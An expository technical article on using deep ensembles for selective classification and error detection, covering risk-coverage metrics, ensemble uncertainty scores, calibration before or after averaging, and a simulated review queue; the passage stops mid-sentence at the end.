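# Deep ensembles for selective prediction and error detection

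## Rejecting doubtful predictions, and what a deep ensemble is

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model answer only when its answer is likely to be right. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, normally returns a class for every input, even a blurred scan or a loan application unlike any in its training data. A selective classifier adds a rule that accepts some of these predictions and rejects the others. The rule relies on a score that ranks predictions by how trustworthy they are, and deep ensembles are a standard way to get one. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same architecture, trained independently on the same task, whose predicted probabilities are averaged.

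A person or another model has to handle the rejected cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, imagined a driving network that disengages when it cannot handle a situation and alerts the human driver to take over. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of referring a case to a radiologist when a diagnostic model cannot clearly classify a tumour as benign or malignant. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, suggest that a bank could pass a difficult loan application to a banker, or to a more complex model that uses features requiring too much computation to produce for every applicant. The capacity of this second stage limits how much a classifier can reject. For example, if the radiologist has time for only one scan in five, the model can reject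 at most 20% of scans.

In 1957 Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting doubtful predictions when a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss c. If p is the true probability of the most likely class, answering has an average loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when 1 − p is at most c. If c = 0.1, it should answer only when p is at least 90%. In practice, only a network's estimates of the true probabilities are available, and c can be hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate this difficulty with the disengagement of an autopilot. They instead study the whole trade-off between how many answers a classifier gives and how many of those are wrong, as does much of the later literature.

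### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The first assigns a class to each input x. The second equals 1 where the prediction stands and 0 where the classifier rejects it. In practice g comes from a rejection score κ(x) and a threshold θ: Geifman and El-Yaniv accept a prediction when κ(x) is at or above θ. (Rabanser accepts at or below the threshold, which is the same rule with the sign of the score flipped.) Two quantities then describe performance:

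$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose ten predictions are ranked from highest confidence to lowest, with errors at ranks 7, 9 and 10. A threshold that accepts the top six gives 60% coverage and a selective risk of 0. A lower threshold that accepts the top eight includes one error, so the risk is 12.5%. Accepting all ten gives a risk of 30%, which is the classifier's ordinary error rate. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

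Swapping the predictions at ranks 7 and 8 moves the first error one place lower. The classifier makes the same three mistakes and its accuracy is still 70%, but the risk at 70% coverage drops from 14.3% to 0. If that error were at rank 2 instead, the risk would be at least 12.5% at any threshold that accepts more than one prediction.

| | Errors at ranks 7, 9, 10 | Errors at ranks 8, 9, 10 | Errors at ranks 2, 9, 10 |
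|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 20% coverage | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Risk at 70% coverage | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AURC | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.224 |
| E-AURC | 0.014 | 0 | 0.159 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.952 | 1 | 0.714 |

The last three rows summarize each curve in one number. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) calls it the foremost metric for selective classifiers and shows that it amounts to a reweighted error rate. An error at rank k of n counts at every coverage level from k/n upward, so it adds (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)/n to the AURC. Confident errors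 therefore raise the AURC much more than doubtful ones. In the example, an error at rank 10 of 10 adds 0.01, while an error at rank 2 adds 0.193, about nineteen times as much.

AURC also tends to be higher for less accurate classifiers, since even a perfect ranking includes all the errors at full coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed subtracting this unavoidable part. For a classifier with error rate r and a large test set, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), and the excess over this value is E-AURC. Their example is a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Its error rate was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it answered only the half of the images it was most confident about. A perfect ranking would have reached zero risk at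 71% coverage, with an AURC of 0.048.

E-AURC removes most, but not all, of the effect of accuracy. If a classifier has error rate r, a random ranking has an expected risk of r at every coverage, so its E-AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is about 0.24 for a classifier with 29% errors but only 0.05 for one with 5%. An E-AURC of 0.04 therefore indicates a good ranking for the first classifier but one little better than random for the second.

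Error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking gives 50%. In the first ranking above there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, and the correct one ranks higher in 20 of them. Both AUROC and E-AURC can improve when a classifier becomes less accurate. Suppose the correct prediction at rank 8 turns into an error. The classifier now makes four mistakes instead of three, but they are all at the bottom of the ranking, so its AUROC rises to 100% and its E-AURC falls to 0. AURC does get worse, rising from 0.079 to 0.113. Ensembles and single networks nearly always differ in accuracy, so it matters which of these measures an author uses to compare them.

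All three depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration is a separate property. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. A correction that raises or lowers all the scores while keeping their order can repair calibration, but as Rabanser points out, it doesn't change the ranking.

Using a selective classifier requires choosing one point on the curve. Pugnana and colleagues describe the common way to fix the coverage, which is to set the threshold at a percentile of the confidence scores on held-out data. For a target of 80%, this is the 20th percentile. One can also fix the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv search over thresholds on held-out data and compute an upper bound on the true selective risk for each. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a target error rate of 1%,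 their procedure chose a threshold that accepted 79% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92% on those images. The bound holds with a probability of 99.9%, provided future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

### Maximum softmax probability

A neural classifier ends in one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

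$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest rejection score and requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it softmax response. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and proposed it as the baseline for later methods. Its error-detection AUROC was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 82% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

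Confidence therefore ranks predictions rather well, but it can be badly off as a probability. In the same experiments, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on MNIST. The ranking worked only because correct predictions had even higher confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

Part of the cause is the exponential. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits already gives the larger one a probability of 95%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so modest changes in the logits separate a cautious output from a nearly certain one. Training also moves outputs toward certainty, because each training image usually carries a single label and the loss keeps falling as the network shifts all its probability onto that label, however ambiguous the image. The ranking of predictions by confidence can also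 get worse. Geifman and colleagues followed a network through its training on CIFAR-100 and measured E-AURC among the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence. The ranking of these images was best at intermediate stages, such as epoch 130, and then deteriorated until the finished network was among the worst versions at ordering its own most confident predictions.

### The deep ensemble recipe

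Researchers combined networks because single ones were unreliable, long before softmax confidence became a concern. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed ensembles of similar networks to reduce the errors that remained after careful tuning. They proved, as *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) summarises, that if the networks are wrong on an example less than half the time and make their errors independently, the expected error on that example goes to zero as the number of networks grows. Five classifiers that each err 30% of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority only 16% of the time. Independence rarely holds, however, because networks trained on the same data tend to get the same hard examples wrong.

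Hansen and Salamon wanted fewer errors. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, asked whether the averaged probabilities would also be a better guide to when the classifier is wrong. Their recipe for classification is short:

1. Choose an architecture and a number of members M. The recommended default is M = 5.
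2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the training criterion.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples during training.
5. At prediction time, run the input through every member and average the probabilities class by class.

In symbols, the ensemble's probability for class y is

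$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_1(y\mid x) + p_2(y\mid x) + \dots + p_M(y\mid x)}{M}$$

and every member has equal weight. The highest averaged probability can serve directly as a rejection score, though M sets of probabilities allow other choices too.

The members differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. This proved to create enough variety, because a neural network can reach many different solutions to the same training problem. An older technique, bagging, creates variety by training each member on a random resample of the training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging worsened performance. A resample of the same size as the original, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

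A proper scoring rule grades predicted probabilities so that predicting the true distribution gives the best expected score. Let q be the true distribution of labels for an input, p the predicted one, and S(p, q) the expected score, with higher being better. The rule is proper, in the strict sense that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use, if S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only when p = q. Suppose a smudged digit is a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, predicting 0.7 for the 4 scores −0.61 on average, while predicting 0.95 scores −0.93 and predicting 0.5 scores −0.69. A rule that used the probability itself as the score would not be proper, because predicting a 4 with probability 1 would then score best. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the logarithmic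 score with its sign reversed, so most networks are already trained with a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, a squared error between the predicted probabilities and the actual label, is also proper.

However, properness only concerns the average score over the true distribution. A training set with one label per image contains just one draw from each image's label distribution, so a network can minimise a proper scoring rule on its training data and still be overconfident on new inputs.

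The adversarial step shifts a training input x slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, giving x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), with ε set to 1% of the input's range. The member then trains on both x and x′, which discourages abrupt jumps in its probabilities near the training data. On MNIST this helped at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as more networks were added. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the step as optional. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) omits it and describes the method as training networks independently from different starting weights, then averaging their predictions.

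A deep ensemble of five networks needs five times the training of a single network and, without further tricks, five times the computation for each prediction. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv considered ensembles hard to use for rejection with deep networks for this reason.

### Ambiguous data, limited knowledge and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction can be doubtful because the input itself is ambiguous. The smudged digit above is a 4 in seven cases out of ten, and training on a million more digits would not settle which one the writer meant. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, when the training data do not determine which of several models is right and more data would in principle narrow the choice. The recipe addresses both. Training with a proper scoring rule encourages each member to spread its probability over an ambiguous input, while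 differences between members show where the data did not determine the answer. For the smudged digit, good members would all split their probability roughly 70 to 30. For a style of handwriting missing from the training set, one member might put 95% on the 4 and another 90% on the 9.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and features and as epistemic under another. If the classifier were given the whole postcode around the smudged digit, for example, some of the ambiguity would disappear. Either kind of uncertainty is reason enough to reject a prediction, because both lead to errors.

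Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished two detection problems for which a single score is often used. A misclassified input belongs to one of the known classes and resembles the training data, but the classifier picked the wrong class. An out-of-distribution input belongs to none of the classes, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier, so every possible answer is wrong. A score that does well on the first problem can do worse on the second. On MNIST, maximum softmax probability separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 97%, but it separated digits from typeface characters with an AUROC of only 85%, and the characters received an average confidence of 92%. A risk-coverage curve drawn from digits alone would not show this weakness, or the effect of distribution shift, where the classes stay the same but the data change, as when a hospital replaces its scanner.

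## From several predictions to one rejection score

A deep ensemble of M members produces M sets of class probabilities for each input, but a rule that accepts or rejects inputs needs a single number. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces an ensemble from the measure that summarises its uncertainty, because the same trained members can be used with any of several measures. Switching measures requires no retraining, but it can reverse the order in which a classifier rejects its inputs.

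For example, an ensemble of three members might classify two inputs, A and B, into two classes. On input A, all three members give class 1 a probability of 0.60. On input B, they give it 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05. The average is 0.60 for both inputs, so the ensemble predicts class 1 for both.

### Two kinds of average confidence

Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member m gives class k, and $\bar p_k$ the average of these over the members. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest $\bar p_k$. Averaged confidence is that highest value:

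$$\text{averaged confidence} = \max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

Mean member confidence takes the maximum first and the average afterwards:

$$\text{mean member confidence} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

The order of averaging and taking the maximum matters whenever members favour different classes. On input B, the third member gives class 2 a probability of 0.95, which lowers averaged confidence to 0.60. Mean member confidence averages each member's highest probability, regardless of class, so it is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.95)/3 = 0.90. On input A, both scores are 0.60.

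Mean member confidence is never lower than the confidence of the averaged prediction, because no member's probability for the ensemble's class exceeds that member's own maximum. The two scores are equal when every member's top choice is the ensemble's class. For example, if three members assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55 to the same class, both scores are 0.77, even though the members' probabilities are far apart.

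Chow's rule accepts an answer when its probability of being right is high enough. Averaged confidence is the ensemble's estimate of that probability for the class it returns. Mean member confidence instead estimates how often a randomly chosen member's own answer would be right. On input B, that answer may differ from the ensemble's.

Papers use "average confidence" and "average softmax response" for both mean member confidence, which takes each member's maximum probability and then averages, and averaged confidence, which averages the members' probabilities and then takes the maximum. Pugnana and colleagues, whose benchmark includes ensembles of ten networks, describe their ENS+SR score as the average of the members' softmax responses, and their printed formula is mean member confidence. With a threshold of 0.85, ENS+SR would accept B and reject A, while averaged confidence would reject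 both. The two scores differ by one line of code, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check that the released code takes the maximum before the mean, as the formula does.

### Entropy and its two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H(\bar p)$, and a high value is a reason to reject. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ classes share the probability equally. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For both A and B, predictive entropy is 0.673 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693.

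With two classes, predictive entropy falls as the highest averaged probability rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as averaged confidence does. With three or more, it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, averaged probabilities of (0.50, 0.50, 0) have an entropy of 0.69, while (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) have an entropy of 1.00. The first input would be rejected sooner under averaged confidence, but the second would be rejected sooner under predictive entropy. If the probabilities are accurate, the first prediction is wrong 50% of the time and the second 45%, so averaged confidence gives the right order for avoiding errors.

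Predictive entropy splits exactly into doubt within the members and disagreement between them. Since $\bar p_k$ is an average over members,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\ln \bar p_k$$

Replacing $\ln \bar p_k$ with $\ln p_{m,k} - \ln(p_{m,k}/\bar p_k)$ gives

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\ln\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{disagreement score}}$$

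The disagreement score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each member's predicted distribution and the ensemble average. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is never negative, and it is 0 only when all members give identical probabilities. It is easiest to compute as predictive entropy minus average member entropy.

On input A the members make identical predictions, so all of the 0.673 nats comes from the members' own entropies. On input B those entropies are 0.199, 0.500 and 0.199. Their average is 0.299, which leaves 0.374 nats of disagreement. The third member, the only one to predict class 2, accounts for about 62% of that disagreement.

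Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, call this quantity Jensen-Shannon divergence. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, call it mutual information and use it as their measure of epistemic uncertainty, with average member entropy as the aleatoric part. Suppose we pick a member at random and draw a class from its probabilities. The score is the mutual information between the member and the class, which is how much knowing the member reveals about the class on average. It therefore cannot exceed the smaller of ln M and ln K.

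Heiss and colleagues compare the two situations to consulting several doctors. The doctors may all be too unsure to give a diagnosis, as on input A, or they may give firm diagnoses that contradict each other, roughly as on input B. Predictive entropy is the same for both inputs, although the outputs disagree only on input B. Pugnana and colleagues, who also benchmark an entropy score, explain it by saying that more disagreement among the outputs indicates uncertainty, which is true but doesn't account for the entropy on input A.

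The disagreement score has been criticized because it is highest when the members divide evenly among the classes and each is certain of its choice. One could argue that ignorance is greater when the members' outputs are scattered over every possible mix of probabilities, because members that are all certain at least seem to agree that the input is unambiguous. Heiss and colleagues answer that this certainty usually means little, because the logits of common networks keep growing almost linearly as inputs move away from the training data. Far enough from that data, every member becomes nearly certain of some class. They suggest treating all very high scores alike, which makes little difference for rejection because any sensible threshold would reject all of those inputs.

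Predictive entropy includes both the disagreement score and the uncertainty in each member's own prediction, so using disagreement alone discards the latter. In simulations by Bernardino and Aparicio, disagreement alone found fewer errors than predictive entropy.

### Variance and dissenting votes

Two simpler scores also measure disagreement. The variance of member probabilities, for the predicted class ŷ, is

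$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_{m,\hat y} - \bar p_{\hat y}\right)^2$$

(Some authors divide by M − 1 or sum the variances of all classes.) On input B the variance is 0.155. Variance depends only on the distance between probabilities, while the disagreement score gives more weight to differences near certainty. For two classes and small differences, disagreement is approximately $V / \big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$. Members at 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64 have the same variance as members at 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, but the second group's disagreement score is nearly six times as high. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the estimated chance of error by a factor of five, while moving from 0.60 to 0.64 cuts it by only a tenth.

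The share of dissenting votes is the fraction of members whose top class differs from the ensemble's, regardless of the members' probabilities. On input B it is one in three. The score is easy to explain to someone reviewing rejected cases, but it is coarse. With five members it can take at most six values, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. Most inputs to an accurate classifier have no dissent, so the score cannot rank them against each other. Dissenters can also be the majority. If three members assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 to class 1 in a two-class problem, two of them vote for class 1, but its average probability is 0.38, so the ensemble predicts class 2.

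| Score | Input A | Input B | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| Mean member confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 | A |
| Predictive entropy | 0.673 | 0.673 | tie |
| Average member entropy | 0.673 | 0.299 | A |
| Disagreement score | 0 | 0.374 | B |
| Variance of member probabilities | 0 | 0.155 | B |
| Share of dissenting votes | 0 | 0.33 | B |

### Averaging probabilities or logits

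An ensemble can also average its members' logits and then apply the softmax once. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class, instead of the ordinary average, and rescaling so that the classes add up to 1. A geometric mean is sensitive to values near zero, so one member that gives a class almost no probability can pull the ensemble's probability for that class close to zero, even when the other members rate it highly.

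Bernardino and Aparicio give a two-class example in which three ensemble members output logits of 3, 3 and −7, and a positive logit favours class 1. The mean logit is −0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42 for class 1, so averaging logits predicts class 2. The members' probabilities for class 1 are 0.953, 0.953 and 0.001, with a mean of about 0.64, so averaging probabilities predicts class 1. If the third logit were −5, the mean logit would be positive and both methods would predict class 1. Changing it from −5 to −7 moves that member's probability by less than 0.006 but reverses the prediction when the ensemble averages logits. Networks tend to be overconfident, and averaging probabilities limits the effect of any one overconfident member.

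When the members' logits are close together, the two methods give nearly the same probabilities, but they can still give different labels to an input near the decision boundary. Changing the labels also changes which predictions are errors, so Bernardino and Aparicio fix the labels before comparing scores. Any difference in the errors found can then come only from the ranking.

The entropy identity holds only when the ensemble averages probabilities, not logits. Suppose two members have logits of 0 and 6. Their average entropy is 0.355 nats, but the probability from their mean logit, 3, has an entropy of 0.191 nats. Subtracting the average entropy from this gives a "disagreement" of −0.164 nats, which has no sensible meaning.

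### Calibration before or after averaging

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct a network's calibration. It divides the logits or log probabilities by a number T and applies the softmax again. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. One chooses T on held-out data to minimise a proper scoring rule, usually cross-entropy. With an ensemble, one can apply the scaling before or after averaging.

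Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend scaling after averaging. They reason that averaging generally makes predictions less confident, since by the entropy identity the entropy of the average is at least the average entropy of the members. This helps if the members are overconfident. But if they are already calibrated, their average is underconfident, and the gap is larger because the average is usually more accurate than the members.

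With two classes, a calibrated forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). Averaging the members' probabilities raises this implied error by their variance V and lowers the actual squared error by V, relative to the members' averages. If the members are calibrated, the ensemble's implied squared error therefore exceeds its actual squared error by twice the average variance. On input B, the members' probabilities imply an average squared error of 0.085 and the ensemble's probability implies 0.240, a difference equal to the variance of 0.155.

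Rahaman and Thiery measured this on CIFAR-100 with the full training set. To compute calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
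| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

Calibrating the members first made the ensemble's calibration more than twice as bad. This helps explain conflicting results in the literature. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites many studies in which ensembling improved calibration and others in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members. Rahaman and Thiery point out that early studies mostly used overconfident members, and averaging happens to correct overconfidence. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, are typically underconfident, and averaging makes the underconfidence worse.

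They also tried applying a single temperature to all members before averaging, chosen to give the best averaged prediction. This worked about as well as scaling afterwards. The chosen temperature left the individual members slightly overconfident, and averaging then brought the ensemble close to calibration. They prefer scaling afterwards because it is simpler. In their experiments with small training sets, it could halve the calibration error of a standard ensemble. For CIFAR-10 they fitted the temperature on only 50 images.

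For a rejection score, the order of the steps has a further consequence. Scaling after averaging applies one function to the averaged probabilities, so the predicted class stays the same, and with two classes the ranking does too. Scaling before averaging changes how much each member contributes, which can change both. Inputs A and B, which tie on averaged confidence, show the effect:

| | Input A | Input B |
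|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| T = 0.5, after averaging | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| T = 0.5, before averaging | 0.692 | 0.647 |
| T = 2, after averaging | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| T = 2, before averaging | 0.551 | 0.556 |

Applying a low temperature before averaging gives A higher confidence than B, while a high temperature gives B slightly higher confidence. With three or more classes, scaling after averaging can also reorder inputs, because the new maximum depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, averaged probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) rank above (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) on confidence, but at T = 0.5 the maxima become 0.51 and 0.63.

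The advice to scale after averaging therefore concerns the accuracy of the probabilities. It matters when applying Chow's rule to reject every prediction below 90% confidence, but much less when rejecting the least confident fifth of predictions. Rahaman and Thiery compared the median predictive entropy of CIFAR-10 test images with that of images from unrelated classes, and found that scaling after averaging widened the gap from 0.36 to 0.52. A temperature below 1 can widen such a gap without changing how the inputs are ranked, so the wider gap is not in itself evidence of better detection.

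### Scaling the two kinds of uncertainty separately

A single temperature raises or lowers all of an ensemble's uncertainty together, but Heiss and colleagues argue that the uncertainty within members can be too high while the disagreement between them is too low, or the reverse. Learning rate, batch size and other training settings affect how much the members differ, and people usually choose these settings without considering that effect. Too much regularisation (training penalties that keep a network simple), for example, tends to make each member too uncertain and the members too alike. A higher temperature would then make the ensemble even less confident on familiar inputs, where it is already underconfident, and a lower one would make it overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

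Their method, JUCAL (Joint Uncertainty Calibration), uses two constants. With $f_m$ for the logits of member m and $\bar f$ for the members' mean logits, the calibrated prediction is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature applied to every member before averaging. The constant c₂ scales each member's distance from the mean logits. JUCAL uses a grid search to pick the pair with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. If c₂ = 1, JUCAL reduces to the shared temperature that Rahaman and Thiery tested, and if c₂ = 0, it averages logits instead of probabilities.

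c₂ has almost no effect on inputs where the members agree, so changing it can alter the ranking. Suppose three members all have a logit of 2 on one input, and logits of 1, 3 and 5 on another. With both constants at 1, the averaged confidences are 0.881 and 0.892, so the input with scattered logits ranks higher. Setting c₂ to 2 leaves the first at 0.881 and lowers the second to 0.740. A larger c₂ can also raise confidence. On input B, it raises the averaged confidence from 0.60 to 0.64, because each member's probability moves closer to 0 or 1 and two of the three members favor class 1.

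Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. They used language models of 17 million to 770 million parameters that other researchers had already fine-tuned. The ensembles had 5 or 50 members, added one at a time by how much each improved the validation score. They mixed architectures, so they were not deep ensembles in the strict sense. JUCAL lowered cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the datasets, five members with JUCAL did better than 50 members with ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting the two constants took a few minutes on a CPU.

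They also measured ranking by the average error rate over all rejection rates, which is AURC under another name. Temperature scaling after averaging had no visible effect on AURC, as expected, because it leaves the order almost unchanged. JUCAL improved AURC on most datasets. Both JUCAL and plain temperature scaling before averaging improved a second measure, the AUROC for separating each class from the rest, on every dataset. Rahaman and Thiery found that calibrating members first harms the calibration of the average. Both findings can hold, because calibrating members first can improve an ensemble's ranking and still leave its probabilities too low.

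## When disagreement helps to find errors and when it does not

Networks that differ only in their random seeds have learned from the same examples. If they classify an input differently, those examples did not determine its class, and at most one of the answers is right. Rejecting such inputs first therefore seems sensible.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives an example from a bird classifier that first detects attributes such as leg colour and then uses them to pick a species. On a photograph of a groove-billed ani, five independently trained detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average is 0.52, and about two thirds of the entropy of that average comes from disagreement between the detectors. The classifier misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, which is also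 dark all over. Across the test set, disagreement about the species had a rank correlation of −0.46 to −0.48 with being correct, so the classifier tended to be wrong more often when disagreement was higher.

Ranking by disagreement can miss likely errors because disagreement is only one part of predictive entropy. If every member gives a smudged digit the same 70/30 split between two classes, disagreement is zero, although the answer will be wrong 30% of the time. If two members assign probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 to the same class for a clear digit, they disagree slightly, so the ranking would reject the clear digit before the smudged one.

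*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) turns this objection into a general argument. To keep the average loss on accepted inputs as low as possible across all rejection rates, one should rank the inputs by expected loss. Suppose the true class probabilities are those of one member, picked at random. The chance that the ensemble's answer is wrong is then 1 minus averaged confidence. This total splits into two parts:

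$$1-\max_k \bar p_k = \underbrace{\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}\right)}_{\text{doubt within members}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}-\max_k \bar p_k\right)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The second part, disagreement, is the members' mean confidence minus the confidence of their averaged prediction. It is zero whenever all members favour the same class. For input A of the previous section, on which all three members gave 0.60, the total uncertainty of 0.40 is all doubt within members. For input B, on which the members gave 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05, the same total consists of 0.10 of doubt within members and 0.30 of disagreement. Both inputs have the same estimated chance of error, so there is no reason to reject one before the other. In an experiment with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, rejecting by total uncertainty worked better than rejecting by either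 part alone.

However, this argument assumes that the averaged probabilities are accurate. If an ensemble is overconfident on the inputs where its members disagree, two inputs with the same averaged confidence can have different error rates, and disagreement could distinguish them.

### A simulated review queue

Bernardino and Aparicio built a model in which this can happen. They had in mind a newsroom that screens videos with automatic detectors and has people check a small part of the output. Each simulated case has a label y of −1 or +1, with equal probability, and member m returns the logit

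$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

The constant μ sets how far apart the two classes are. The term u is ambiguity in the case itself, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and it moves all members together. The term ε_m is each member's own noise, with standard deviation τ₀ in an ordinary regime (60% of cases) and τ₁ in a shifted regime (the other 40%). If τ₁ is larger than τ₀, members scatter more widely on shifted cases.

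The main simulations set μ = 1, s = 0.5 and τ₀ = 0.3. They combine eight ensemble sizes, from 3 to 50 members, with five ratios of τ₁ to τ₀, from 1 to 6, for 40 settings. Each setting has 200 repeated studies of 15 groups, with 1,006 cases per group. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities to label every case, and these labels stay fixed while the ranking changes. Reviewers see the top 10% of cases in each group, and the outcome is the share of all errors that are among these cases.

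Disagreement alone captured fewer errors than predictive entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The ensembles were wrong on 2.3% to 9.7% of cases, so the queue was always large enough to hold every error.

Two cases in a ten-member ensemble show how this happens. The first is an ordinary case with a mean logit of 0.2, close to the decision boundary. The second is a shifted case with a mean logit of 1.5, and τ₁ is 0.9. At typical levels of scatter, the second case has about five times the disagreement score of the first. But under the model's formulas, a classifier that uses the mean logit has an 18% chance of being wrong on the first case and about a 0.01% chance on the second. Ranking by disagreement therefore fills the queue with cases like the second, while ranking by entropy puts the first ahead.

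The shared term u makes disagreement less useful for detecting errors as the ensemble grows. With μ = 1 and s = 0.5, u alone pushes the logits to the wrong side of zero in 2.3% of cases, without changing their spread. With 50 members the individual noise nearly averages out, so u causes most of the remaining errors. Disagreement was also the worse score when both regimes had the same noise, partly because a few members give only a rough estimate of the logits' spread, which adds random variation to the ranking.

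Scatter can still be useful as a second signal beside confidence. For an ensemble that averages logits, let r be the distance of the mean logit from zero. The chance of error in regime z is

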